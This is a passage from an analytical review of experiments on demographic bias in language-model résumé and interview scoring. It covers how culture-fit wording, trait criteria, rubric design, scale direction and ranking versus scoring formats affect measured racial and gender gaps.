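where $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. Every applicant then has the same neutral value for race, while everything at right angles to that direction stays the same. This reduced the average racial gaps in the Meta setting to less than 1 point, and kept average gaps below 2.5 points in every setting tested. It also largely removed the gap between colleges, which is some evidence that race was behind it.

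The correction reduced general ability only slightly, with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falling by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. It also raised the share of applicants that Gemma-3 12B accepted in the Meta setting from 54% to 67%. Mistral became even stricter, accepting 33%, yet its racial gap was almost zero. A strict hiring bar therefore seems to magnify an existing racial preference rather than create one. Employers can use this method only if they have access to the model's internal activity, which the companies behind Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o don't provide.

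### A later test with almost no effect

*Minimal But Conditional*, a July 2026 preprint, describes an attempt to provoke bias in three newer models by combining weaker candidates, a more relaxed prompt and the kind of culture-fit language employers use. The effects of race and gender were very small at first and remained so under these conditions.

The experiment included a positive control, a comparison that should produce a difference if the test works. The control was a real difference in candidates' quality, which the models detected. They also preferred applicants who looked more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the résumés were constructed, and only a modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. The one open-weight model of the three responded to a few explicit signals of minority status.

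| | Karvonen and Marks | *Minimal But Conditional* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight, released between 2024 and mid-2025 | Three that were current in mid-2026 |
| Culture treatment | Careers-page text with company name and locations | Culture-fit language |
| Other pressure | Top-10% limit | Weaker candidates, relaxed prompt |
| Positive control | None | Real differences in quality |
| Race and gender gaps | Up to about 12 points on average | Very small |

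The models' ages may explain the disagreement. Developers may have trained the preference out of newer models, or the three in the preprint may never have had much of it. Without culture text, the later models in Gao and colleagues' audit that favoured Black names did so by at most 3 points. Researchers could describe a gap of that size as either very small or discriminatory, so the two studies' results without culture text may not differ much. The main disagreement is over the effect of adding that text.

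Meta's careers page describes an employer that wants original thinkers and risk-takers, while culture-fit language usually describes one that wants someone who will blend in. If a model is predicting what the employer would like, Meta's text might strengthen a preference for Black and female applicants, and culture-fit language might weaken it. This could explain why culture-fit language didn't produce a gap like the one with Meta's text, but not why the gaps were so small before anyone added culture-fit language.

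The hiring bar also affects whether these experiments can detect a preference. Weakening the candidates and imposing a top-10% limit should both bring more applicants close to being rejected. But if the candidates are so weak that the model would reject them under any name, the results can't reveal a preference. It is therefore more informative to compare settings in which the models accept similar shares of applicants.

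The answer format can also create or hide a gap between groups. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 620 versions of résumés with different ethnic cues. When the models had to choose between two versions, one group appeared to win only 0.39 times as often as another, though the order and content of the résumés also had strong effects. When ties were allowed, most models declared one at least 94% of the time. When the models scored the résumés, the scores differed only very slightly. Karvonen and Marks's yes-or-no question is a kind of forced choice, since a model that is almost evenly split between yes and no must still pick one. A graded score could make the same model look close to neutral.

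The positive control makes the preprint's result more convincing because it shows that the models didn't ignore the résumé. But it doesn't show that they registered the applicant's race, and a small gap is more informative if a separate check shows that they did. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind full profiles, the models were right at least 98% of the time for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab versions. They were right only 8% of the time for White versions, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. In Chen and Xiao's experiment, the rate at which models recovered the intended group from faint cues ranged from 9% to 69%.

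Running the Meta prompt on the preprint's three models would be the simplest way to choose between these explanations. A large gap would suggest that the text explains the difference rather than the models, and a small gap would suggest the reverse.

### When the prompt asks for fit

Culture-fit language changed how models treated different groups in at least one experiment. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that job adverts stressing cultural fit lowered the scores of both non-White and White candidates. Black candidates' average fell from 8.45 out of 10 with adverts that promised a bias-aware evaluation to 6.25 with the cultural-fit adverts, while White candidates' average fell from 7.16 to 6.16. Hispanic and Asian candidates also still scored higher than White candidates with the cultural-fit adverts, but by a smaller margin.

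The fit wording therefore removed most of non-White candidates' advantage but did not put them at a disadvantage. This weakens the suggestion that the models treated the workplace as mostly White, since White candidates should then have scored higher. They did so in only one of the six models, an older and smaller Mistral, by 1.27 points.

The experiment had no neutral advert, so it can't show how much of the change came from the inclusive wording raising some scores and how much from the fit wording lowering them. The candidates also had no résumés, so the models had little to judge them by except a stated race and a sentence saying that the person was exploring new opportunities.

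Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that wording had a similar effect on the gender gap in scores. Adverts full of words such as "competitive" and "dominant" lowered women's average score by 0.82 points compared with adverts that stressed cooperation and support. Men's scores fell by 0.26, which was not statistically significant. As a result, women scored 0.42 points higher than men with the cooperative adverts but 0.13 lower with the competitive ones. The two sets of adverts were for different jobs, but the effect on women was nearly as large when the models received only the descriptions, without the job titles.

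The question put to the model can matter as much as the wording of the advert. According to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), some models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and models rated the women as better qualified. But they recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar recommended for men.

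Unlike these experiments, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) requested a separate score for fit. The study gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, each under twelve male and twelve female names. The prompts were in Japanese and named a fictional Japanese employer. The models scored each applicant from 1 to 10 on relevance to the role, professional experience, "Japanese Workplace Cultural Fit" and overall quality.

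Women scored higher than men with the same résumé, by 0.16 points overall and 0.14 points on cultural fit. Dividing each difference by how much it varied from pair to pair gives 0.22 overall and 0.18 on fit. A proper test for amplification would compare fit with a skills criterion and divide by the spread of scores across applicants. The overall score may also partly reflect the fit score. Still, if vagueness strongly amplified these models' preference for women, the gap should have been larger on fit than overall.

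The direction of the effect is just as hard to reconcile with the stereotype account. Women hold about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so a model that compared applicants with a typical Japanese manager should have marked women down for fit, at least in the management roles. Hoffstedde and colleagues suggest that the models applied a general preference for diversity rather than knowledge of Japanese workplaces. This was a weaker test than it could have been, because the résumés were American ones that Claude had converted into the Japanese format, and their career histories remained American.

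Hoffstedde and colleagues also told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the applicant's name and gender completely. The overall gap went from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change well within the range of chance. Removing the name, however, eliminated nearly all of the women's advantage, on cultural fit as well as overall, in the four models that reliably graded the anonymous résumés. GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time when a privacy marker replaced the name.

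## Tests of trait scores and of the personal details behind them

An application without a name can still reveal a lot about who wrote it, through languages, clubs, hobbies and manner of speaking. If a vague criterion lets a model count such details, they should affect a score for "positive impression" or "fit" more than a score for skills. Several studies test parts of this link between personal details and trait scores. None scored the same documents on both a trait and a checkable skill, so none can establish that vague criteria amplify bias, although one comes fairly close.

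### Interviews from the UK and India

Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Filters*, recorded 200 job seekers answering five interview questions on video, for a professional job that the questions left unspecified. Half were students at an Indian university. The other half lived in the UK or Ireland and spoke English as their first language. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers replaced names, cities, universities and employers with placeholders. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on statements under four headings:

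- hireability, for example whether a recruiter would see a "top-notch" candidate
- positive impression, for example whether the speaker looked competent
- self-promotion, for example whether the speaker made people aware of their accomplishments
- storytelling, a single statement about telling a clear and concise story

GPT-4o gave the Indian transcripts significantly lower scores than the UK ones under all four headings, and Gemini did so under all but self-promotion. Under the other three headings, median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for UK transcripts.

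There was no criterion for skills or knowledge to compare with these impressions. We can still compare the four headings with each other, because the published test statistics let us calculate how often a randomly chosen Indian transcript would outscore a randomly chosen UK one, counting a tie as half a win. If the groups did not differ, every figure in this table would be 50%.

| Heading | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
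|---|---|---|
| Hireability | 24% | 20% |
| Positive impression | 23% | 20% |
| Self-promotion | 39% | 47% |
| Storytelling | 21% | 25% |

Self-promotion is mostly about things a reader could point to in the transcript, such as a mention of qualifications, whereas hireability and positive impression are judgments of the person. If vague criteria amplify bias, we would expect a smaller gap on self-promotion, and the gap is much smaller. But a reader can also check, at least roughly, whether someone tells a clear story, and the gap on storytelling is about as large as any. Another possible explanation is that the Indian speakers talked about their achievements just as readily but had fewer to talk about.

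That is quite likely, because the two groups were not well matched. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the UK participants were 30 or older and about a third were not students. The questions covered topics such as work experience and leadership, and someone who has worked for ten years has more to say about both. No human recruiters scored the interviews, so we don't know how large a difference they would have seen. Speech recognition also makes more mistakes with non-Western accents, but when Rao and colleagues checked 30% of the transcripts, most of the errors were in names, which the placeholders replaced.

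Rao and colleagues suspect that the models prefer Western ways of speaking. To test this, they ran a regression that predicted each score from the speaker's country and five features of the language: variety of vocabulary, sentence length, readability, hedging words and assertive words. These features did not fully explain the gap. After controlling for them, UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, 0.49 on positive impression, 0.28 on self-promotion and 0.83 on storytelling.

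The regression also gives little support to their suggestion that the models penalise the long, formal sentences of Indian academic English. Its readability measure depends on sentence length:

$$\text{readability} = 206.8 - 1.015 \times \text{words per sentence} - 84.6 \times \text{syllables per word}$$

With readability held constant, one more word per sentence lowers the predicted hireability score by 0.014. But it also lowers readability by about one point, which raises the predicted score by 0.016, so the two effects nearly cancel. The same happens for the other three scores. An extra tenth of a syllable per word, however, adds about 0.14 points to hireability. The models apparently gave higher scores for longer words, and sentence length made little difference.

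The vocabulary measure is also hard to interpret. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so it falls as people talk for longer and repeat common words. Its negative association with storytelling may only mean that longer answers scored higher, since the regression didn't include length.

In a second test, GPT-4o rescored 50 of the Indian transcripts, each under eight names that signalled different combinations of gender, caste and region of India. Caste and region had no significant effect. Gender had a small effect on hireability and positive impression, but follow-up comparisons did not confirm it. These results do little to explain the gap between the countries. The first test used no names, so names can't have caused that gap, and the second test included no UK names.

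That leaves style and substance as possible causes. Style alone can matter, since Chen and Xiao got small models to reverse many of their decisions by rewording résumés without changing the qualifications. To find out how much it matters here, someone could rewrite the Indian answers in British idiom, keeping every fact, and score them again.

### What languages and hobbies reveal

Résumés make it easier to hold qualifications constant. Tan and colleagues used 4,100 résumés, consisting of one original for each of 100 real Singapore job adverts and 40 expanded versions of each original. The added details suggested that the candidate was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman. For example, a Chinese man's résumé might mention a robotics club and a hobby of building computers, and a Malay man's might mention practising the martial art silat and helping with crowds at Friday prayers.

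Models could easily tell which group each résumé was meant to suggest. Tan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's guesses for a group that are right ($P$) with the share of that group's résumés that it finds ($R$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The tested models scored from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender, where 1 is a perfect score. Volunteers in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 and 0.96 respectively, so the cues were not subtle. The prompt also told the models to guess from stereotypes and gave a worked example of a rugby player who knows Italian and Spanish. The results therefore show that models can identify a group when asked, but not whether they do so unasked while scoring an application.

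The researchers then removed the details one category at a time and had Gemini 3 Flash guess again. For ethnicity, the model's F1 score stayed near 0.97 or higher as long as the languages remained, and fell to 0.13 without them. The researchers conclude that language is the main cue to ethnicity. But they always removed languages last, after the volunteering at mosques and the classical Indian dance, so the test shows only that languages are enough to identify ethnicity. An employer who deleted only the languages would probably do little to hide it.

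Predicting gender accurately depended on combining several details. The F1 score was 0.47 with languages alone, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering as well, and 0.98 with hobbies too.

These details also affected the results. When models compared each expanded résumé with the original, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, while Indian men and women averaged about 6.6. When models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, Chinese men again came first on average and Malay women came last. Ranks exaggerate the differences, though, because a group can come last by a very small margin. Tan and colleagues also counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score for a job. In the average model, the best and worst groups differed by 6.3 percentage points on this measure.

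Some of the added details could be useful at work, so the researchers checked whether job fit explained the ranking. Chinese résumés did best in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which makes it unlikely that a few technical hobbies were responsible. The researchers also tested four of the models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The Chinese version won most often with every model, but its lead over the lowest-ranked version ranged from 0.8 points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini.

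None of the adverts listed language skills, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer there could value Mandarin without saying so. The test treats languages separately from hobbies, but it can't distinguish Mandarin's usefulness from the ethnicity it suggests.

This study has no trait criterion, only an overall score for how well the résumé matches the job description. The prompt didn't mention personality or culture, yet the hobbies and languages still affected the score. These results fit poorly with the permission mechanism, because models evidently don't need a criterion for cultural fit to use such details, though one might lead them to use more.

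Asking for a short rationale before the verdict didn't stop these details from affecting it. The average gap between the groups that fared best and worst rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the top-score measure. But the change wasn't consistent across models. The gap grew for nine and shrank for nine in the comparisons, and grew for ten and shrank for eight in the top-score measure.

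### Trait words and salary estimates

Applicants may also describe their own characters in words that people associate with men or women. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the male résumés drew salary estimates 1% to 3% higher than the female ones, but the two sets differed in both names and descriptive wording. To separate the effects of names and wording, the researchers combined each kind of name with each kind of wording in 300 of the résumés. Four models estimated salaries in two roles, regular recruiter and senior expert, which gives eight cases.

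Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, by 1.0% to 2.9%. A male name, honorific and pronouns raised it in only four, by 1.2% to 2.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, the name had no detectable effect in either role.

Masculine traits may not explain the models' higher estimates, because each version had a sentence about colleagues and a leadership phrase as well as an adjective such as "decisive". The phrases for men included "senior manager" and "board committee chair", while one of those for women was "people manager". Senior managers usually earn more, so a model unaffected by gender or personality would also have raised its estimate. In the main experiment, men's estimates were still higher when both versions said "business leader", but the names differed too, and no experiment changed only the adjective.

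A salary estimate puts a loosely defined judgement on an objective scale. A dollar amount means the same thing for every group, whereas the standard for a word like "impressive" can shift between groups. This could help explain why Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men, while several studies of ratings and interview decisions found one for women. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reported both patterns in the same models.

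Another explanation does not involve shifting standards. An estimate of someone's salary is partly a forecast, and women earn less than men on average. A model could therefore give women lower estimates without rating them as less able, although an employer who set pay by those estimates would still pay women less.

The models' written recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for assertiveness, but mostly because the models repeated words that the researchers had put into the résumés. The difference therefore gives little support to shifting standards. With the wording held constant, the name had a detectable effect in only one of 16 tests, in which the models described men as slightly less assertive.

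In some runs, Keita and colleagues told the models to estimate the salary from the name only, although the prompt still contained the whole résumé. The gap between estimates for men and women grew in eight of ten combinations of model and role. For DeepSeek as a regular recruiter, it grew from 2.3% to 4.5%. This fits the idea that models rely more on expectations about gender when they give less weight to other evidence. But telling a model to use the name also implies that the name ought to matter, so the researchers treat these runs as a stress test.

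The study has no matched objective criterion either, such as a count of years of relevant experience, so we can't check whether the wording would have changed that too. Most of the models were small or old, and OpenAI has since retired one of them, GPT-3.5.

### Whether skills count equally for every group

A personal detail could change how much an applicant's skills count without changing the average score. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, looked for this effect using data from Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers. They made 10,800 profiles of software developers, one for every possible combination of skills, experience, daily rate, past ratings and other attributes. The first names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated, on a ten-point scale, how likely each freelancer was to be hired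 for each of 16 projects.

On average, a female or Arabic name changed the score by 0.002 points or less. Having too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points, and having no completed projects or ratings on the platform lowered it by 1.2.

The average effect of an Arabic name was zero, but the effect varied with the rest of the profile. Among men whose profiles matched the project perfectly, those with Arabic names scored 0.026 points lower than those with European names. Too little experience lowered Arab-named men's scores by 0.071 points less than European-named men's, so inexperienced Arab-named freelancers scored 0.045 points higher than their European-named equivalents. An empty platform record lowered Arab-named men's scores by 0.068 points more, which left them 0.094 points behind.

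The scores had a standard deviation of 1.3, so even the larger disadvantage is small, at about 0.07 standard deviations. The pattern is still interesting because ratings and completed projects are evidence of reliability, which is closer to a trait than years of experience are. Perhaps Arab-named men needed more evidence of reliability to get the same score. Women and Arab-named men also scored slightly lower for remote projects, where a client can't watch the work being done, which would fit that explanation.

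The result for experience fits the missing-evidence account less well. Wang and colleagues found that models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more when work experience was missing. In this study, a lack of experience hurt women and Arab-named men less than it hurt European-named men. The two studies tested different models, occupations and groups, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but together they show that missing evidence doesn't always hurt the same groups most.

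Hoffmann and colleagues asked the model for a single probability and no trait scores, so their design can show whether it weighed objective evidence differently by group, but not whether the gap between groups would have been larger for judgements of reliability than for judgements of skill. When they had the model rank freelancers side by side instead, demographic characteristics mattered more. Other evidence also suggests that direct comparison reveals preferences that separate scores hide.

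### Competence, agency and fit on the same résumés

The hiring simulation by Nghiem and colleagues comes closest to a matched comparison. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, a small open model from Google, scored résumés from 1 to 10 on competence, agency (roughly, initiative and self-direction) and overall fit with the job. The eight résumés in each of the 5,000 sets were identical except for names that suggested different races and genders.

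The table shows the share of score variation associated with the group that the name suggested. This measure adjusts for how widely each criterion's scores vary, so the columns are comparable.

| Judge | Competence | Agency | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.11% |
| Gemma | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.03% |

The square roots of these shares are closer to the standardized gaps defined earlier. On that measure, calculated from the unrounded test statistics, both judges showed an effect of names on fit about one and a half times as large as the effect on competence. With Gemma, the effect on agency was nearly three times the effect on competence. The pattern was much the same in a second batch of résumés.

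So the order matches what amplification predicts if competence counts as the most objective of the three criteria. That assumption is generous, because competence is also a judgement about a person, and readers could easily disagree about what shows it. Fit here means fit with the job, not with a company's culture. The tests treat each criterion separately, so they don't establish that the effects on fit and competence differ, and Gemma's effect on competence was not statistically significant in the first batch.

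The largest of these effects accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in scores. It also did not follow the usual stereotype, since GPT-4o-mini gave its highest average fit scores to Black and Hispanic women and its lowest to White and Asian men.

Nghiem and colleagues then replaced the résumés with the models' own summaries. The scores became less stable mainly when the judges saw only the evaluative sentence. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of candidates whose eight versions differed by at least two points on fit rose from 5.4% with the full résumé to 14.0% with that sentence alone. With Gemma, it rose from 8.1% to 20.6%. Adding back the three factual sentences brought both figures close to their original levels.

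Two similar descriptions of the same candidate for a chief executive's job received very different scores for agency. The model credited the candidate with "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and listed "staff management" under a Black man's name. An automatic classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 for agency and the second 0.90.

The names don't account for all of this instability. Each version had its own newly written sentence, and eight different sentences will produce a wider range of scores than one résumé, whatever names are attached. Of the cases where changing the name altered the tone unusually strongly, 72% to 88% were also unusually unstable when the model ran again with the same name. The evaluative sentence seems to have added mostly noise. That noise is still a problem for an applicant who gets the worse sentence, and Nghiem and colleagues suggest running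 the model twice and sending the unstable cases to a person.

### From personal detail to trait score

These experiments support the first part of the route much better than the last. Models can work out someone's ethnicity and gender from ordinary details, and such details can change an overall score or a salary estimate. The evidence that these details change trait scores more than skills scores is limited to the tiny differences Nghiem and colleagues found and a small gap on self-promotion between two groups of interviewees who differed in age and experience. Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a model may take hobbies into account when scoring almost any criterion.

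Researchers could test the permission mechanism directly with little work. They could take Tan and colleagues' résumés, with and without the added details, and have a model give each one a score for required skills and a separate score for cultural fit. If the mechanism is right, the details should change the fit score but not the skills score.

Interpreting a positive result would be harder, because a detail can be both a demographic cue and a legitimate reason for a higher score. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, propose a way to separate the two. They built 60,800 résumés from American population statistics, so that names, addresses, education and experience go together roughly as they do in the population. Write $Y_x$ for the score that an applicant would receive as a member of group $x$. The total effect of belonging to group 1 instead of group 0 then splits into three parts:

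$$E[Y_1] - E[Y_0] = \text{BIE} + \text{RIE} + \text{NDE}$$

BIE is the part that passes through education and experience, which American law may allow an employer to consider. RIE is the part that passes through name and address, and NDE is the rest. If a group loses three points for having less experience and gains three because a model prefers its names, the total is zero, and an audit of average scores alone would show no difference. Yu and colleagues report that average scores did not reveal several patterns of discrimination in the eight models they tested.

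The method requires someone to decide in advance which details are qualifications and which are proxies. This is easy enough for a degree or a surname, but speaking Mandarin, belonging to a robotics club and telling a polished story could be either, depending on the job. If the employer has defined fit as explaining technical work clearly to clients, storytelling is relevant and helping at a mosque is not. If the employer has only written "cultural fit", nobody has a basis for sorting these details or for saying how much of the resulting gap is bias.

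## How the design of a rubric changes the bias that is measured

An employer who defines "cultural fit" in the rubric gives the model criteria to apply. This may shrink the score gap between demographic groups, but it can also change how high the scores are, how widely they spread and how often they repeat. Most of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on rubric design measured only these other effects.

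A rubric can be unreliable without treating groups differently. If listing a scale from 5 down to 1 lowers every score by 0.3, both versions of a résumé in a paired test lose 0.3, and the gap between their scores stays the same. The gap changes only if the new format affects one group's résumés more than the other's, and an experiment without demographic cues can't detect that.

### Defined and undefined criteria

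Rubin and Grissom (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Assess Short Text Responses*, had six models grade answers from aspiring school principals in Tennessee about how they would hire teachers. Each model received the rubric alone, the rubric with scored examples, or the rubric with examples and a step-by-step reason for each score. Rubin and Grissom measured agreement with trained human scorers by the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scorers agree about the differences between answers. Adding examples to the rubric raised the correlation by 0.07 on average, and adding examples with reasons raised it by 0.10. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the gains were at most 0.06.

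On written answers, models and humans agreed more about concrete items, such as which of two job candidates the principal preferred, than about how "strong and convincing" the principal's reasoning was. For a separate interview question, Rubin and Grissom replaced that vague item with four narrower ones, whose instructions name things to look for, such as references or sample lessons. GPT-5's agreement with the human average on these four items was 0.80 with the bare rubric, compared with 0.64 on a set of yes-or-no items. Defining a judgement may therefore make it as easy to score consistently as a checklist. But the interview answers were also about five times as long as the written ones, so the scorers had more evidence to judge.

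Rubin and Grissom also checked whether the models' scores differed by race or sex more than the human scores did. Pooled over the six models, 4 of 38 comparisons were significant at the 5% level, when chance would produce about two. The vague reasoning item wasn't among the four. On its five-point scale, the models' racial gap differed from the human one by 0.02 points, but probably only about 18 of the 141 answers came from people who weren't White, so the true difference could be nearly half a point. One of the four concerned "school culture fit", which the models identified more readily in women's written answers than the human scorers did. However, that item records whether a principal wants teachers who fit the school, so it doesn't test grading people on fit.

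*Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching* (Vaishampayan, Leary et al., 2025) compared GPT-4 with human raters on 736 real résumés. It used only concrete criteria (work experience, skills, education and certifications), scored from 1 to 5 by how far the applicant fell short of or exceeded the job's minimum requirements. Work-experience scores for Black and White applicants differed by 0.49 standard deviations with GPT-4 and 0.54 with the human raters. Skills scores differed by 0.37 and 0.33, respectively. The published figures are all positive, so they don't show which group scored higher. They also don't measure bias, because the applicants themselves differed, but they show that concrete criteria don't guarantee similar scores for the two groups.

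GPT-4's scores differed most by gender on certifications, which should be among the easiest criteria to check. The gap was 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.03 in the human scores. A missing scoring anchor is the likely cause. When a job required no certificates and the applicant had none, the humans gave a 3, for meeting the requirements, while GPT-4 gave a 1. If men and women listed certificates at different rates, perhaps because they applied for different jobs, GPT-4's rule would produce a gender gap even though the criterion is objective. On 198 résumés chosen for large disagreements between the human and GPT-4 scores, a prompt with clearer steps and an example raised the number of exact matches on certifications from 34 to 122. The published group differences come from the original prompt, so it is unclear whether the better prompt closed the gap.

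Vaishampayan and colleagues suggest that concrete criteria gave names less influence over GPT-4 than the broad questions in earlier studies did, such as whether to hire someone. That is plausible, but they did not test a vague criterion for comparison.

For schoolwork, nobody seems to have run a language-model version of Quinn's experiment, in which the same story is graded under two names, with and without a specific rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) varied the prompt and found that short keyword lists generally produced more accurate scores than longer rubric-style prompts when models scored several traits of an essay. The "bias" it measured was a consistent difference between model and human scores, not a difference between groups of students.

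### Scoring without a rubric

*AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) could cause a similar confusion, because it uses "discrimination" to mean the ability to tell better work from worse, not the unequal treatment of demographic groups. Four open models rated AI-written treatment recommendations for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. Some of the recommendations came from a system that had reference documents, which should have made them better.

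Without a rubric, average scores were between 74 and 78 out of 100 on all seven clinical questions. With a rubric written for each patient, the averages ranged from 27 to 66. The middle half of the scores covered a range 1.7 to 3.7 times as wide, and the gap between the better and worse recommendations was 1.8 to 5.1 times as large. The rubric also made the four raters disagree more with each other. Part of the change may come from how the scores were calculated, because the models scored each element of the rubric separately but gave a single number when they had no rubric.

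If résumé scores behave the same way, adding a rubric could widen the raw demographic gap while making the grading fairer. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and a gap of 1 point between two groups without a rubric, and a standard deviation of 20 and a gap of 2 with one. The rubric doubles the raw gap, but the standardized gap, which is the raw gap divided by the standard deviation, falls from 0.125 to 0.1. A shortlist of the top applicants depends on the standardized gap.

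### Scale direction, labels and paraphrases

Even a rubric's numbering affects the scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scale so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the worst, without changing the descriptions. They converted each reversed score $s$ back with $6-s$ and compared it with the original score. They also ran the original rubric twice to account for ordinary variation between runs.

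On a set of summaries, GPT-4o-mini gave the same score 90% of the time when rerun, but only 65% of the time when the scale was reversed. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. Reversing the scale lowered agreement by more than two percentage points, beyond the effect of rerunning, in 30 of the 35 combinations of seven models and five datasets. Kim and colleagues recommend averaging scores from both directions, which reduces the dependence on either one but doubles the number of requests.

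The order and labels of the scale points also affect scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) found that describing the points from 5 down to 1 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, and replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18–20%. Adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 changed about 45%. These figures include some changes that would occur just from rerunning the same prompt.

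None of these experiments included demographic cues, and a model could fail the reversal test badly without having a bias gap. If a model gives nearly everything the same score, such as a 4, regardless of what that score means, this may even hide a bias gap.

Shifts in strictness can still create gaps among real applicants, who don't come in matched pairs. When *LLM Judges as Raters* compared versions of the same model family, an upgrade moved average essay scores by up to 133 points out of 1,000. If an employer's provider upgrades the model halfway through a recruitment round, late applicants face a different standard, and a group that tends to apply later gains or loses as a result. Rewording the rubric can also change which models are strict. After a paraphrase, the ranking of models from strictest to most lenient barely changed for Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed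 considerably for English ones (0.56).

### Scoring criteria together or separately

Adding cultural fit to a rubric might change an applicant's skills score, even if the skills criterion stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares models' verdicts when they assess one criterion at a time with their verdicts when they assess the whole list. On medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of the criteria. Every verdict matched in 36% of the conversations, which is roughly what an 11% chance of change per criterion would produce. On another dataset, with only three criteria scored from 1 to 5, the same model gave matching scores 70% of the time.

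Random variation between runs can't explain the changed verdicts, because every model gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the prompt stayed the same. The experiment treats the separate verdicts as the reference, but the changed verdicts aren't necessarily worse, since a model might sometimes interpret a criterion better when the prompt includes the whole rubric. The results also don't show whether criteria interfere more for some groups of people than for others. Researchers could test this by scoring skills with and without a cultural-fit criterion in the same prompt and comparing the bias gap on skills.

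The halo effect is one likely form of this interference, and separate requests roughly halved it in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

### Scores and rankings

*Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias in LLM-Based Resume Evaluation*, by Bamgbelu, Teleki and colleagues, measured demographic gaps, unlike most work on format. The researchers gave identical résumés names that suggested a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman, and had four models either rank the four versions or score each one alone. In the rankings, White women's names came first in 40% of trials and Black men's names came last in 35%, compared with the 25% expected from an unbiased model. In the separate scores, every difference between groups was less than 1 point out of 100.

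Rewording the prompt in eight ways barely changed the order of the groups. Instructing the models to evaluate blind produced the smallest differences between groups but didn't remove them. The direction of the bias differed between models, with GPT favouring Black men's names over White women's. This is a brief research poster and it compared overall judgements, so it can't show whether ranking people on fit would be more biased than ranking them on skills.

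A slight demographic preference can decide every ranking of otherwise identical résumés, but among real applicants it matters only when two of them are almost tied. Rankings are therefore good for detecting a preference but overlook how rarely it may change a real decision, so they are a poor measure of harm unless the employer's own system also ranks applicants side by side.

Scoring people one at a time doesn't reliably remove bias. Tan and colleagues used résumés that signalled demographic group through languages and hobbies instead of names. Groups still differed in how often they got the top score, even after the researchers removed an instruction to use the full range of scores. In FAIRE, Wen and colleagues found that some models favoured different groups when scoring than when ranking, so an employer who tests one format and deploys the other learns little about bias in its own system.

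### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to delete a subjective criterion such as cultural fit. If the earlier estimates from FAIRE are right, leaving out cultural fit would have reduced GPT-4o's average gain for résumés that mentioned Asian students from 0.37 points to about 0.26. But in the Japanese experiment by Hoffstedde and colleagues, the gap on fit was slightly smaller than the overall gap, so deleting it would probably not have helped. Deleting the criterion also discards information. Castleman and colleagues found that models can recognise evidence of softer qualities such as curiosity when a résumé contains it, and these qualities are part of the job for a nurse or a sales manager. The criterion may also move to the interview, where a person applies it with no clearer definition than before.

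Employers can instead replace the trait with behaviour a reader could point to. Purdue's programme did this with "contagious enthusiasm" and got more consistent grades, though it didn't compare demographic gaps. However, a precise criterion can still be a proxy for demographic group. "Has managed staff in a paid job" is easy to check, but it excludes someone who ran a food bank with thirty volunteers, and people with less access to paid management jobs will more often have only unpaid experience. A grammar criterion can also be a proxy. Kucia and colleagues found that models marked grammar and conventions more harshly than human raters did. If applicants who learned English later make more such errors, a grammar criterion will consistently count against them, even for jobs that involve no writing.

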